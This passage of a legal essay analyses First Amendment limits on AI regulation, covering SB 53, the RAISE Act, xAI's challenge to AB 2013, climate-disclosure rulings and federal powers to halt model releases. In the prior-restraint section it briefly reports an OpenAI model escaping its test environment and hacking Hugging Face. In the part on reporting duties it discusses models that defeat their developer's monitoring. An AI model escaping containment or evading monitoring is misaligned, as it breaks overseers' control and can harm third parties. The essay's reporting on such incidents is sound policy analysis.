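A frontier developer could try to fit that description, because the threshold and the $500 million revenue test leave very few companies with the heavier duties, and those companies produce a great deal of text. The state would rely in reply on a later case, from 1994, in which the Court applied intermediate scrutiny and allowed Congress to treat cable operators differently because of a special feature of their medium: they physically controlled which channels reached a home. California can point to a special feature too, since the largest training runs tend to produce the most capable models. That argument will weaken if smaller models become equally dangerous, so the state has a constitutional as well as a practical reason to take its yearly review of the definitions seriously.

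### When a development rule becomes an output rule

A rule about training can still regulate speech. Suppose a bill required developers to train their models to say that a disputed election was fair. Developers would do this training long before release, but an official could check compliance only by asking the model about the election and judging its answer. A court would almost certainly treat the rule as a viewpoint-based regulation of speech. A duty to train models to give both sides of the abortion debate equal space would not favor either side, but it would still dictate content.

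Testers must read a model's answers even to learn whether it can help a novice grow a virus, so a development rule that requires reading answers isn't necessarily a speech rule. A better way to tell whether a rule regulates speech is to imagine two models with the same abilities and opposite opinions. A weapons test should give the same score to a model that condemns terrorism and one that praises it if both give the same technical help, while a test of political balance would have to score them differently.

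Between these extremes, the change is gradual. A duty to test for weapons assistance uses the model's answers as evidence of what it can do. If the state then sets a maximum score, the developer has to change what the model will explain, so the rule limits answers, although for a very good reason. SB 53 does not do this because each company sets its own thresholds. New York's office could use its rulemaking power to set a passing score without new legislation, but it should then expect a harder constitutional challenge.

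Rules about training data seem technical, so it is easy to misjudge whether they regulate speech. A requirement to record where data came from has little to do with a model's views. Requiring developers to remove detailed protocols for growing dangerous viruses limits what the model can explain but does not favor a side in a public debate. Requiring them to remove "misinformation" would bring back the content regulation that a bill limited to catastrophic risks avoids. To prevent this, a drafter can state that the act authorizes no rule about the opinions a model expresses, and define each required test by a task, such as breaking into a network, instead of by a subject of conversation.

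## Writing disclosure duties that survive a compelled-speech challenge

SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers choose their own tests and thresholds but require them to describe these in writing, partly for the public and partly for the state. Courts have blocked several laws that compelled companies to describe risks. The closest test for frontier AI laws is xAI's suit against AB 2013, a California law on training data. The Ninth Circuit heard the case in November 2026. Nine days earlier, the court ruled on two climate-disclosure laws in an opinion that may matter even more for SB 53.

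### Three California laws that failed

In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018), the Supreme Court made compelled disclosures harder to defend. California had required licensed crisis pregnancy centers, which counsel women against abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost family-planning services, including abortion. Unlicensed centers had to state on site and in their advertisements that they were not licensed medical facilities.

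The centers won by five votes to four. The Court held that the lenient Zauderer test did not apply to the first notice, because it described the state's services instead of the centers' own and because abortion is a controversial topic. The notice failed even intermediate scrutiny, partly because California could have advertised its programs itself. The second notice stated a plain fact about the center, but it also failed because California had shown only a hypothetical harm and because a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed 29 words of government text in as many as 13 languages. The Court added that it was not questioning long-accepted health warnings or factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

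Lower courts have since struggled to decide what makes a fact controversial. In 2019, as Sokhansanj and Arnold recount, the Ninth Circuit upheld a Berkeley ordinance that made shops warn customers about radiation from phones carried in a pocket, because the warning did not force retailers to take sides in a heated political dispute. But later panels struck down cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the danger. A drafter therefore has to consider scientific disputes as well as political ones, and both are common in AI.

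*NetChoice v. Bonta* (August 2024) concerned a California law on children's use of the internet. Before launching a service that children were likely to use, a company had to write a report on the risks to them, including exposure to harmful content, and plan how to reduce those risks. The Attorney General could demand the report but had to keep it confidential. The Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment applied anyway. It applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement because the law made companies give opinions about which content harms children and then act on those opinions. In the court's view, this came close to making companies censors for the state. But the judges suggested that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might raise no First Amendment problem.

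The Ninth Circuit decided *X Corp. v. Bonta* three weeks later. The case concerned AB 587, which required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how their terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, misinformation and similar categories, and on how they enforced those rules. The trial judge had applied Zauderer and let the law stand. The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that the reports were not commercial speech. In the judges' examples, reprinted on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, a company would have had to reveal whether it regarded rhetoric from campus protests as hate speech, or posts about election fraud as misinformation. Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, notes that the panel treated the duty as content-based and found it too broad for the state's purpose.

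The panel accepted that a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies might be commercial speech. The problem with AB 587 was the state's list of topics, which turned a description of a company's rules into a statement of its views.

### AB 2013 and xAI's complaint

AB 2013 requires the developer of any generative AI system that Californians can use to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. The summary must address twelve topics, most of them plainly factual. The factual topics include the sources or owners of the datasets, the rough number and types of data points, whether the data contains copyrighted works or personal information, when the developer collected it, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Two topics require the developer to explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose and why it cleaned or modified them.

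The law covers releases since January 1, 2022 and has no minimum company size, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). It contains no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's general unfair competition law.

xAI, the maker of Grok, sued on December 29, 2025. It claimed that AB 2013 compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, takes its trade secrets without compensation in violation of the Fifth, and is unconstitutionally vague. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

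xAI's trade-secrets claim depends on how much detail the law demands. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks it may help xAI that the law also covers older models, since a company would hardly have expected to disclose data it gathered before the law existed. But OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without suing, and OpenAI's is especially general. If the Attorney General accepts summaries like that, xAI will struggle to show that compliance would reveal anything valuable.

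xAI argued that AB 2013 was content-based because it exempts some security, aviation and defense systems. Sokhansanj finds this argument weak because the exemptions depend on what a system is for and don't favor any message. xAI also argued that the state's real concern was bias in AI, a politically controversial subject, and that courts should limit Zauderer to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising. Limiting Zauderer this way would threaten many laws outside AI, including those that require financial and health disclosures.

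### Judge Bernal's ruling

On March 4, 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal of the Central District of California refused to block the state's AI model training disclosure law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* excerpts his reasoning.

Bernal first considered whether the summaries were commercial speech, because strict scrutiny would probably have applied if they were not. The summaries do not advertise anything, but the Ninth Circuit has also treated disclosures as commercial when they inform people about an actual or potential transaction, and Bernal thought the summaries would help customers choose between models. For instance, a user who wants reliable medical answers may care whether a model was trained on medical data.

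xAI replied that California hoped to influence what Grok says by exposing data it considered biased. The language xAI quoted came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill. Bernal would not attribute a supporter's argument to the legislature, and he found nothing in the statute about steering a model's output. California was a little lucky here. If the bill's author had used the same words, xAI would have had much better evidence of a purpose to influence speech.

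Bernal said he might be inclined to find the summaries factual and uncontroversial, as Zauderer requires, but he applied the stricter Central Hudson test. He reasoned that the Supreme Court has made only limited use of Zauderer outside rules on misleading advertisements, and that AB 2013 is even further from that setting than an earlier case in which the Court had preferred Central Hudson. Under the stricter test, xAI can use evidence to contest both the usefulness and the extent of the summaries.

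xAI had little evidence at this early stage, and Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. Still, he warned that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" on its First Amendment claim. Evidence might later show that high-level summaries do little to help consumers make important decisions, or that the law goes further than transparency requires. He noted that satisfying consumers' curiosity is generally not enough by itself to be a substantial state interest.

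The warning exposes a conflict in the law's design. General summaries protect California against the trade-secrets claim, but the more general they are, the less they help customers and the weaker the state's position under Central Hudson. A drafter can reduce the conflict by requiring developers to disclose a few precise facts that customers use and rivals can't exploit, such as whether a developer trains on customers' conversations.

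The vagueness claim fared worse. Bernal reasoned that the list of topics explained what "high-level summary" meant, and he noted that xAI had used "dataset," a word it called unclear, without difficulty throughout its complaint.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in case No. 26-1591. Its opening brief in May called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. In July, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, answered that the summaries give consumers facts for choosing a model and are "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports.

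Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting California, addressed each of xAI's arguments in a friend-of-the-court brief. xAI contended that commercial speech covers only speech that proposes a transaction. The nonprofit replied that the Supreme Court's definition includes the word "usually", which xAI had left out. xAI also argued that it had no economic motive to publish the summaries. But food companies have no economic motive to disclose saturated fat either, and the point of compelled disclosure is to obtain information that the seller would prefer to withhold.

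The comparison with *X Corp.* was a stronger argument for xAI, because AB 2013 also requires developers to disclose purposes. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology responded that explaining why a developer cleans its data reveals no political opinion, and that the developer writes the explanation in its own words. It also used against xAI an argument the company had made at a February hearing, where it compared training data to ingredients to defend its trade secrets. That comparison makes AB 2013 look rather like an ingredient label.

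The nonprofit has a strong argument from Ninth Circuit precedent about which test applies. In the Berkeley phone case, the court held that Zauderer can apply even when the state is not trying to prevent deception. Bernal's reason for avoiding Zauderer is hard to reconcile with that holding, although he may have anticipated where the Supreme Court is heading.

The brief is less helpful to California on bias. It argues that bias is a technical problem, as when a traffic model trained only on weekdays predicts weekend traffic badly. That is often true, but the brief also cites legislative analyses that list identifying bias among the law's benefits, which supports xAI's account of the state's purpose. A drafter who means the technical problem should write "unrepresentative data" instead of "bias", which can also mean political slant.

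In another brief on California's side, the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that promote accurate information about commercial products (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). Its position shows that not all defenders of free speech see compelled disclosure as a threat. In its September reply, xAI maintained that even a partial list of its sources could show rivals which data to collect.

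A three-judge panel heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. According to Popular AI, the appeals court had not published a decision by November 28, Bernal had paused the case in his own court, and developers still had to post their summaries. The panel is deciding only whether to block enforcement of the law against xAI while the suit continues.

At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. xAI (2026) had raised the same concern in a Supreme Court brief in March, arguing that the Ninth Circuit's approach to commercial speech had no limiting principle. The question arises for AB 2013 because the summary it requires is "not limited to" the twelve topics it lists, and a closed list would have given California's lawyer an easier answer.

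### The climate-disclosure ruling

On November 9, 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge by business groups to two California climate laws. SB 253 makes companies with more than $1 billion in revenue report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 makes companies with more than $500 million publish reports on their climate-related financial risks. The panel let California enforce SB 253's duty to report emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys. It found that all of SB 261, and SB 253's duty to report emissions by suppliers and other third parties, probably violated the First Amendment.

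The majority treated data on a company's own emissions as factual information about its operations that matters to investors. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority's comparison of these disclosures to "product warnings in capital markets". The majority applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether Zauderer could apply. It also credited studies finding that mandatory reporting had reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%.

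Disclosures about third parties' emissions were too loosely connected to a company's own business to count as commercial speech, so the duty to make them faced strict scrutiny. SB 261 also faced strict scrutiny, but for a different reason. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The majority considered these value-laden judgements on a politically contested subject. It thought California could instead encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly.

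The ruling is preliminary, and a larger Ninth Circuit panel or the Supreme Court may review it. While it stands, it probably helps California against xAI, since facts about training data resemble facts about a company's own emissions. Ninth Circuit panels must ordinarily follow earlier published decisions, so xAI will struggle to persuade this panel that only speech proposing a sale is commercial speech. xAI can still argue that investors need emissions figures more than chatbot users need dataset summaries.

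### Four duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

**Publishing a safety framework** resembles publishing existing terms of service, which the *X Corp.* panel thought a state might require. The framework tells the public how a company runs part of its business. The comparison isn't exact, because both acts require a large developer to have a framework and prescribe its ten subjects. So a company with no policy on the dangers of internal model use, for example, must form one. But most of the subjects are matters of engineering and management, such as securing model weights or using outside testers, whereas AB 587's topics were contested categories of speech. New York's stricter wording may even be safer than California's, because how a company "handles" a risk is a practice it can describe, while how it "approaches" one could be partly a matter of philosophy.

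**The duty to publish risk assessments** is the most vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge after *Sanchez*. A developer can report which tests it ran, who ran them and how the model scored as facts about its own product, but it has to make a prediction to say whether those scores amount to a foreseeable and material risk of mass death.

**Confidential reports to the state** are not exempt from the First Amendment, as *NetChoice* shows. California's confidential summaries of internal-use risk contain the same kind of prediction as the public ones. Confidentiality still helps the state's case, because the company does not have to disparage its product in front of customers. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law requiring drug makers to report product-specific economic information to a state agency. xAI has tried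 to distinguish the case by arguing that reporting to government differs from public disclosure. That distinction is doubtful, since the Oregon agency publishes whatever is not a trade secret, but if courts accepted it, SB 53's confidential reports would be easier to defend.

Incident reports are safer because they mostly describe events, such as a death after someone tampered with model weights. Reports on a model's deception are the exception because they depend on a judgement about catastrophic risk. A drafter could require a report whenever a model defeats its developer's monitoring outside a test, and let the state judge the risk. This would produce more reports, some of them trivial.

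SB 53's allowance for redactions also reduces the trade-secrets problem, as Sokhansanj points out. AB 2013 has no such clause.

**The ban on false statements** restricts speech instead of compelling it, so the disclosure cases matter less. Misleading commercial speech gets no First Amendment protection, and a developer that tells customers about tests it never ran comes close to fraud. But not every statement about catastrophic risk is commercial. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and rejected the idea that falsity alone removes protection. If a chief executive writes in a newspaper that the company's models could never cause a catastrophe, a court might treat the article as part of a public debate. The acts' good-faith exception would probably protect an honest but mistaken author. A drafter could also limit the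 ban to the documents the act requires and to statements made to customers, investors or officials.

### Whether an assessment of catastrophic risk is an opinion

A company challenging SB 53 would rely heavily on *Sanchez*. SB 261 had the same revenue threshold as SB 53's heavier duties and also required companies to assess future harm under headings the state chose. Researchers disagree about how likely AI is to cause mass death, and the disagreement has become political. Some people regard the whole subject as hype, while others want to stop building the most powerful models over the risk. The company would argue that publishing a "catastrophic risk" assessment forces it to accept one side's description of the problem. It could add that the court in *NetChoice* disapproved of a duty to give opinions about a risk and then mitigate it, which is roughly what a safety framework involves.

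California might reply that developers write the assessments themselves and are free to conclude that the risk is negligible. This is a good answer to a claim that the state dictates what a company says, but a poor answer to *Sanchez*, because SB 261 failed even though it also let companies choose their own words and conclusions.

The state has a better argument about the subject of the assessment. SB 261 made companies predict how legislators, courts and public opinion would affect them. SB 53 concerns what a company's own product can do, which engineers can test by experiment. Carmakers' crash tests also predict injuries, but few people would call their results ideological. The harms also differ, because the harm in *NetChoice* was exposure to content, so a company had to decide which speech was bad for children. A developer assessing whether its model could help someone release nerve gas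 does not have to decide whether the gas would be harmful.

This argument is weaker when an assessment covers the conduct of people outside the company. Many of the catastrophes on SB 53's list require a criminal, and *Sanchez* treated reports on third parties' conduct as too remote from a company's own business. An assessment of the model's abilities and the developer's safeguards is therefore easier to defend than an estimate of how many terrorists might want to use the model, which looks more like the forecasts in SB 261.

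Linking the disclosures to a commercial transaction is also difficult. A business that buys a coding assistant has little reason to ask whether it could help a poisoner, since the victims would probably be strangers. But emissions also mainly harm strangers, and the *Sanchez* majority accepted that emissions matter to investors. California could argue that a catastrophe would ruin a developer's investors and disrupt its business customers, but it would need evidence. The panel rejected the state's argument that the climate laws prevented misleading claims, because the record did not support it. Figures like the 7% to 8% cut in emissions will be hard to find for AI, because SB 53 has required frameworks only since January 2026 and the disasters it addresses are rare.

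If a court applied strict scrutiny, it would surely accept that preventing mass death is a compelling interest. Narrow tailoring would be harder to show, since leading developers already publish frameworks and test results voluntarily, and a judge might think encouragement was enough. California could answer with Anthropic's warning that competition may push companies to cut back on disclosure. The other alternative in *Sanchez*, direct regulation, would mean binding safety standards, so a company that used this argument to defeat SB 53 might then face a law closer to SB 1047.

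Under current Ninth Circuit law, the factual parts of SB 53 seem likely to survive, but a required conclusion about overall risk might not. New York may be in a stronger position because the Second Circuit applied Zauderer in 2001 to Vermont's labels for products containing mercury, even though the labels were meant to protect health and the environment rather than to prevent deception.

Drafters can limit what they lose if a court blocks part of the law by putting the duties to disclose test results and overall judgements in separate subsections and stating that each can operate without the other. In *Sanchez*, the panel sent SB 253 back to the trial court to decide whether the rest of the law can operate without the duty on third-party emissions. If it cannot, California may also lose the reporting duty that the panel approved.

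### Rewriting a clause

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts instead of judgements, to connect each disclosure to a product and how the company develops or uses it, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. They also suspect that judges are more cautious about disclosures that make a product look harmful than about those that explain how it works. The following invented clause ignores most of this advice:

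> Every six months, a large frontier developer shall publish a report stating how it defines hate speech and misinformation, how often its models produce each, and what it is doing to reduce them.

Even the apparently factual part, the frequency, depends on opinion, because nobody can count misinformation before deciding what is false. A developer would have had to decide in 2020 whether to count an answer suggesting that Covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory, and might have decided differently two years later. Much of the clause repeats the mistake in AB 587. A version confined to catastrophic risk could read:

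> When a large frontier developer releases a frontier model, it shall publish a list of the tests it ran, or paid others to run, of the model's ability to help a person make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. For each test, the list shall give the date, tester, model version, safeguards in place and result. A developer that ran no such test shall say so. The developer may omit trade secrets and details that would help someone make a weapon, and may add any comment it wishes.

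The table scores both clauses from 0 (easy to attack) to 2 (easy to defend). The middle column shows SB 53's duty to summarize risk assessments, for comparison. The scores are rough judgements, and a court would not decide a case by adding them up.

| | Hate speech and misinformation | SB 53's risk summaries | Weapons tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact or judgement | 0: the company must define both terms | 1: test results mixed with predictions | 2: what the company did and found |
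| Link to the product | 1: covers the model's answers, but also the company's views | 1: covers the model, but also what criminals might do with it | 1: covers a named model, but few buyers choose by these results |
| Political controversy | 0: a central dispute in US politics | 1: people dispute how likely catastrophe is | 2: almost nobody defends these weapons |
| Total | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The rewrite does not strengthen the disclosure's link to the product. Schools and employers probably care more about whether a chatbot insults people than about its score on a virology test. A drafter could strengthen the link by requiring developers to include the list in the documentation they give business customers, who may want it for their own security reviews.

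The public would also learn less under the rewritten clause than under SB 53. A score of 60% means little to a reader who doesn't know how a novice or an expert would score, and a developer could choose easy tests. Requiring disclosure of any human comparison scores the tester collected would help with the first problem while still compelling only facts. Outside experts could criticize a weak choice of tests once they saw the list. The state can also publish its own assessment of what the results mean, since the First Amendment does not stop a government from giving its opinion under its own name.

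A legislature that still wants information about hateful answers can require developers to publish any rules they already have on such answers. The *X Corp.* panel left that option open, provided the state does not choose the categories or demand the company's reasons.

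## Giving government power to block a release

SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 let developers decide whether to release their models. A company with alarming test results may still release the model if it follows its own framework and reports honestly. Many supporters of AI regulation regard this as the main gap in the state laws. By December 2026, members of Congress had drafted several bills that would let a federal official refuse or halt a release, though none had become law. If courts treat releasing a model as speech, each of these bills has to satisfy the rule against prior restraint.

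### What the prior-restraint cases require

Courts are more suspicious of a prior restraint than of a later punishment because a prior restraint keeps the speech from the public, who then can't judge whether the government was right to stop it. But the rule against prior restraints has exceptions. In 1931 the Supreme Court suggested that a government at war could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships.

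In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States*, a judge temporarily stopped the newspaper's series on June 15, 1971, and the Supreme Court lifted the restraint 15 days later by six votes to three. The Court's short unsigned opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden. Mark and Scher attribute to the Court a requirement that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people, but those words come from Justice Stewart's separate opinion, which only one other justice joined. A drafter should still plan for that standard because a challenger will quote it.

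In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), the government persuaded a federal judge in Wisconsin to stop a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge doubted that a reader could build a bomb from the article, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. The reasoning behind the weapons entry in SB 53 is similar, since it also concerns how much a model helps people beyond what they could already do. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had published much of the same information. No higher court reviewed the order, so it is a weak precedent.

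*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a licensing law that required Maryland cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it. The state conceded that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the procedure was too slow and left it to the exhibitor to go to court. In an earlier dispute, a film's distributor had waited four months for a first ruling and six for a final one.

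The Court held that a censor must either grant a license or go to court within a short, fixed time, and must prove that the film is unprotected. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and only preserve the status quo, and the court must decide promptly. In 1971 the Court set specific deadlines by reading a customs statute to require officials to start court proceedings within 14 days of seizing obscene material and finish them within 60.

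### Classic and administrative restraints

Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. A classic restraint forbids someone from publishing particular material, as in the *Progressive* case. An administrative restraint is a licensing scheme, in which a speaker needs permission but can expect to get it if they meet known conditions. They argue that courts will nearly always reject a classic restraint, but can accept an administrative one if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and if the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. In their view, a rule requiring approval for AI models would be administrative, while an order keeping AI research secret would be classic.

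Their distinction fits a bill that makes every developer seek approval, but it fits an emergency order against one named model less well. Such an order singles out one company and forbids it to continue, much like the order against the *New York Times*, even if an agency issues it instead of a judge. A drafter should therefore give a halt order the *Freedman* safeguards and require strong evidence of serious, near-term harm.

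Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI, and that no clear precedent allowed a restraint based on a speculative risk. The government now has better evidence. A press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office says an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. That incident makes a catastrophic cyberattack easier to imagine, but it doesn't prove that the next model will cause one.

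A content-neutral licensing scheme needs fewer safeguards. In 2002 the Supreme Court let Chicago require permits for park gatherings of more than 50 people without the full *Freedman* procedure, because the requirement did not depend on what anyone planned to say. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network might qualify for the same treatment, but a test of whether it explains how to make a nerve agent probably would not. Mark and Scher accept that courts may well treat text-based safety tests as content-based and apply strict scrutiny. They suggest modeling the tests on companies' own safety frameworks, which would help show that the government had targeted only serious risks.

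### The release bar that New York dropped

The original RAISE Act banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it did not set up a licensing scheme. The developer decided whether the risk was unreasonable and could release the model without anyone's approval. If the Attorney General disagreed, the state could sue for a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation, or ask a judge for an injunction.

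The constitutional risk depended on which remedy the state chose. The First Amendment restricts penalties after release less severely than injunctions before release, which would have been close to a classic prior restraint. However, a judge would have decided on any injunction from the start, and the state would have had to prove its case. The act set no deadline for such a lawsuit and had no clause protecting lawful speech. Its biggest weakness was the word "unreasonable", which gave a cautious developer little idea of which models it could release.

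Hochul and the sponsors removed the ban on releasing dangerous models when they negotiated the final law. Under that law, a company may release such a model unless it promised in its own framework to withhold it.

### The federal proposals

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden some state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's definition of catastrophic risk lacked the single-incident rule found in the state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the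 best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption of state law made it harmful overall.

The draft seems to have contained no emergency power to halt a model. That power appeared seven weeks later in the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, describes the Act as the draft's "frontier-oversight core". The Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

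Section 8 of the July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but may overrule that official. The Under Secretary licenses private evaluators to assess the very largest developers, and these evaluators must refer a model to the Secretary within 72 hours of finding such a risk.

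The Secretary can start with a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing why there is no time. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires written findings, lasts 90 days, and can continue only if the Secretary makes new findings. The Secretary must also lift any part of an order that the risk no longer justifies.

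A developer has ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and rule. The Secretary must show the developer the evidence and bears the burden of proof. But the person presiding may be an officer the Secretary has chosen, so the department reviews its own decision. Apart from certain constitutional claims, no court can review the order until the Secretary issues a final one. If the provisional order lapses first, ordinary court review never becomes available.

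The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) emphasizes that section 8 would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department has already acted without such a statute. Lieu's office states that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because of their hacking abilities. The main export-control statute exempts the department's decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so a developer has few grounds besides the Constitution for challenging them. Despite its flaws, section 8 would protect developers more than export law does.

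Trahan later revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares her revision with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The article calls Trahan's bill the least prescriptive of the three, because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

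Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. The announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, promises oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous" AI development. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so the government could block a release by withholding approval. Hashim and colleagues consider this a full licensing regime and think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

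If so, companies already need a kind of permission that no statute governs. An informal system isn't safer under the First Amendment. In 1963 the Supreme Court stopped a Rhode Island commission from sending book distributors notices about objectionable titles, because police followed up with visits and distributors took the notices as orders.

The **SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy (a Republican). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models against federal standards before the companies used or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of the act would take effect after 18 months, but the Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office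 of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this power as one for a "serious and immediate danger" and promises "due process", but doesn't explain the procedure.

Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft proposal that would limit government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Critics called the proposal autocratic and objected to technology firms deciding how many deaths are acceptable. They have reason to be wary of a company that drafts the limits on its own regulator. But those limits would make it much harder for an official to block a model over bias or misinformation.

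Other members of Congress have proposed similar powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that combines a power to block models with a duty of care. A bill from Lieu and a Republican colleague would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

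The table compares the main designs. A dash marks a detail missing from the accounts cited above.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Speed | Review | Speech clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, original | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer, then a court if the state sues | Ordinary litigation | Court decides from the start | None |
| Great American AI Act draft | Apparently no power to block | – | – | – | – |
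| FRONTIER Act, July version | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Immediate order for up to 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | Department hearing, then a court after a final order | None in section 8 |
| MONITOR Act | Release without approval | Commerce Department regulator | – | – | – |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Unacceptable danger, or an emergency | Commerce Secretary | Emergency power almost at once, most other rules after 18 months | "Due process", without details | – |
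| Anthropic's draft | Imminent catastrophic risks | Federal government | – | – | – |

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, which sets out the most detailed of these powers, has no clause that protects lawful speech or bars the Secretary from acting because of a model's viewpoint. Hashim and colleagues mention no such clause in the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act or Trahan's revision.

### How narrow the trigger is

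The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for corporate risk managers, criticizes recent California and federal proposals for assuming that somebody will recognize an imminent catastrophe. It raises the questions of what evidence would justify a shutdown and who would have the authority to order one. The FRONTIER Act clearly specifies who would have that authority but only partly specifies what evidence would justify using it.

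The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and its definition of catastrophic risk is close to SB 53's. "Imminent" therefore describes when the risk exists, not when the harm would happen. If a model available today might help somebody release a virus in three years, the risk is arguably present already, so the Secretary could issue an emergency order. On this reading, the emergency power is much broader than its name suggests. A drafter could narrow it by requiring a finding that catastrophic harm is likely within a stated number of days unless the government acts.

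The weapons entry is also broader than California's. SB 53 requires expert-level help, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires only help that is "not publicly available", and it adds "cyber weapon" to the list without defining the term. A model that explains a newly discovered software flaw to an engineer repairing it may be giving help that is not publicly available. The casualty and damage thresholds would exclude most such explanations, but the Secretary has to estimate casualties and damage before any harm occurs. Because the Secretary may have little time, the bill should define the weapons and the kind of help in terms that are easier to apply than those in a disclosure law.

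The bill sensibly limits guesswork by requiring the Secretary to prepare a technical assessment before making a final finding, using any relevant methods the department has published. But if the department has published none, the requirement does not apply. Congress could require the department to publish methods by a fixed date and allow only provisional orders to be based on anything else.

### Whether approval is a license to publish

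The main objection to an approval requirement is that it resembles England's former licensing of the press. Printers once needed a license before they could publish a book, and the people who wrote the First Amendment knew that system as the standard example of what a free press must not endure. An AI company that needs a certificate before it may offer a model that answers questions about politics and religion is in a similar position. An official who dislikes those answers can hold up the release by delaying the certificate or requesting more tests, and the public may never learn the reason.

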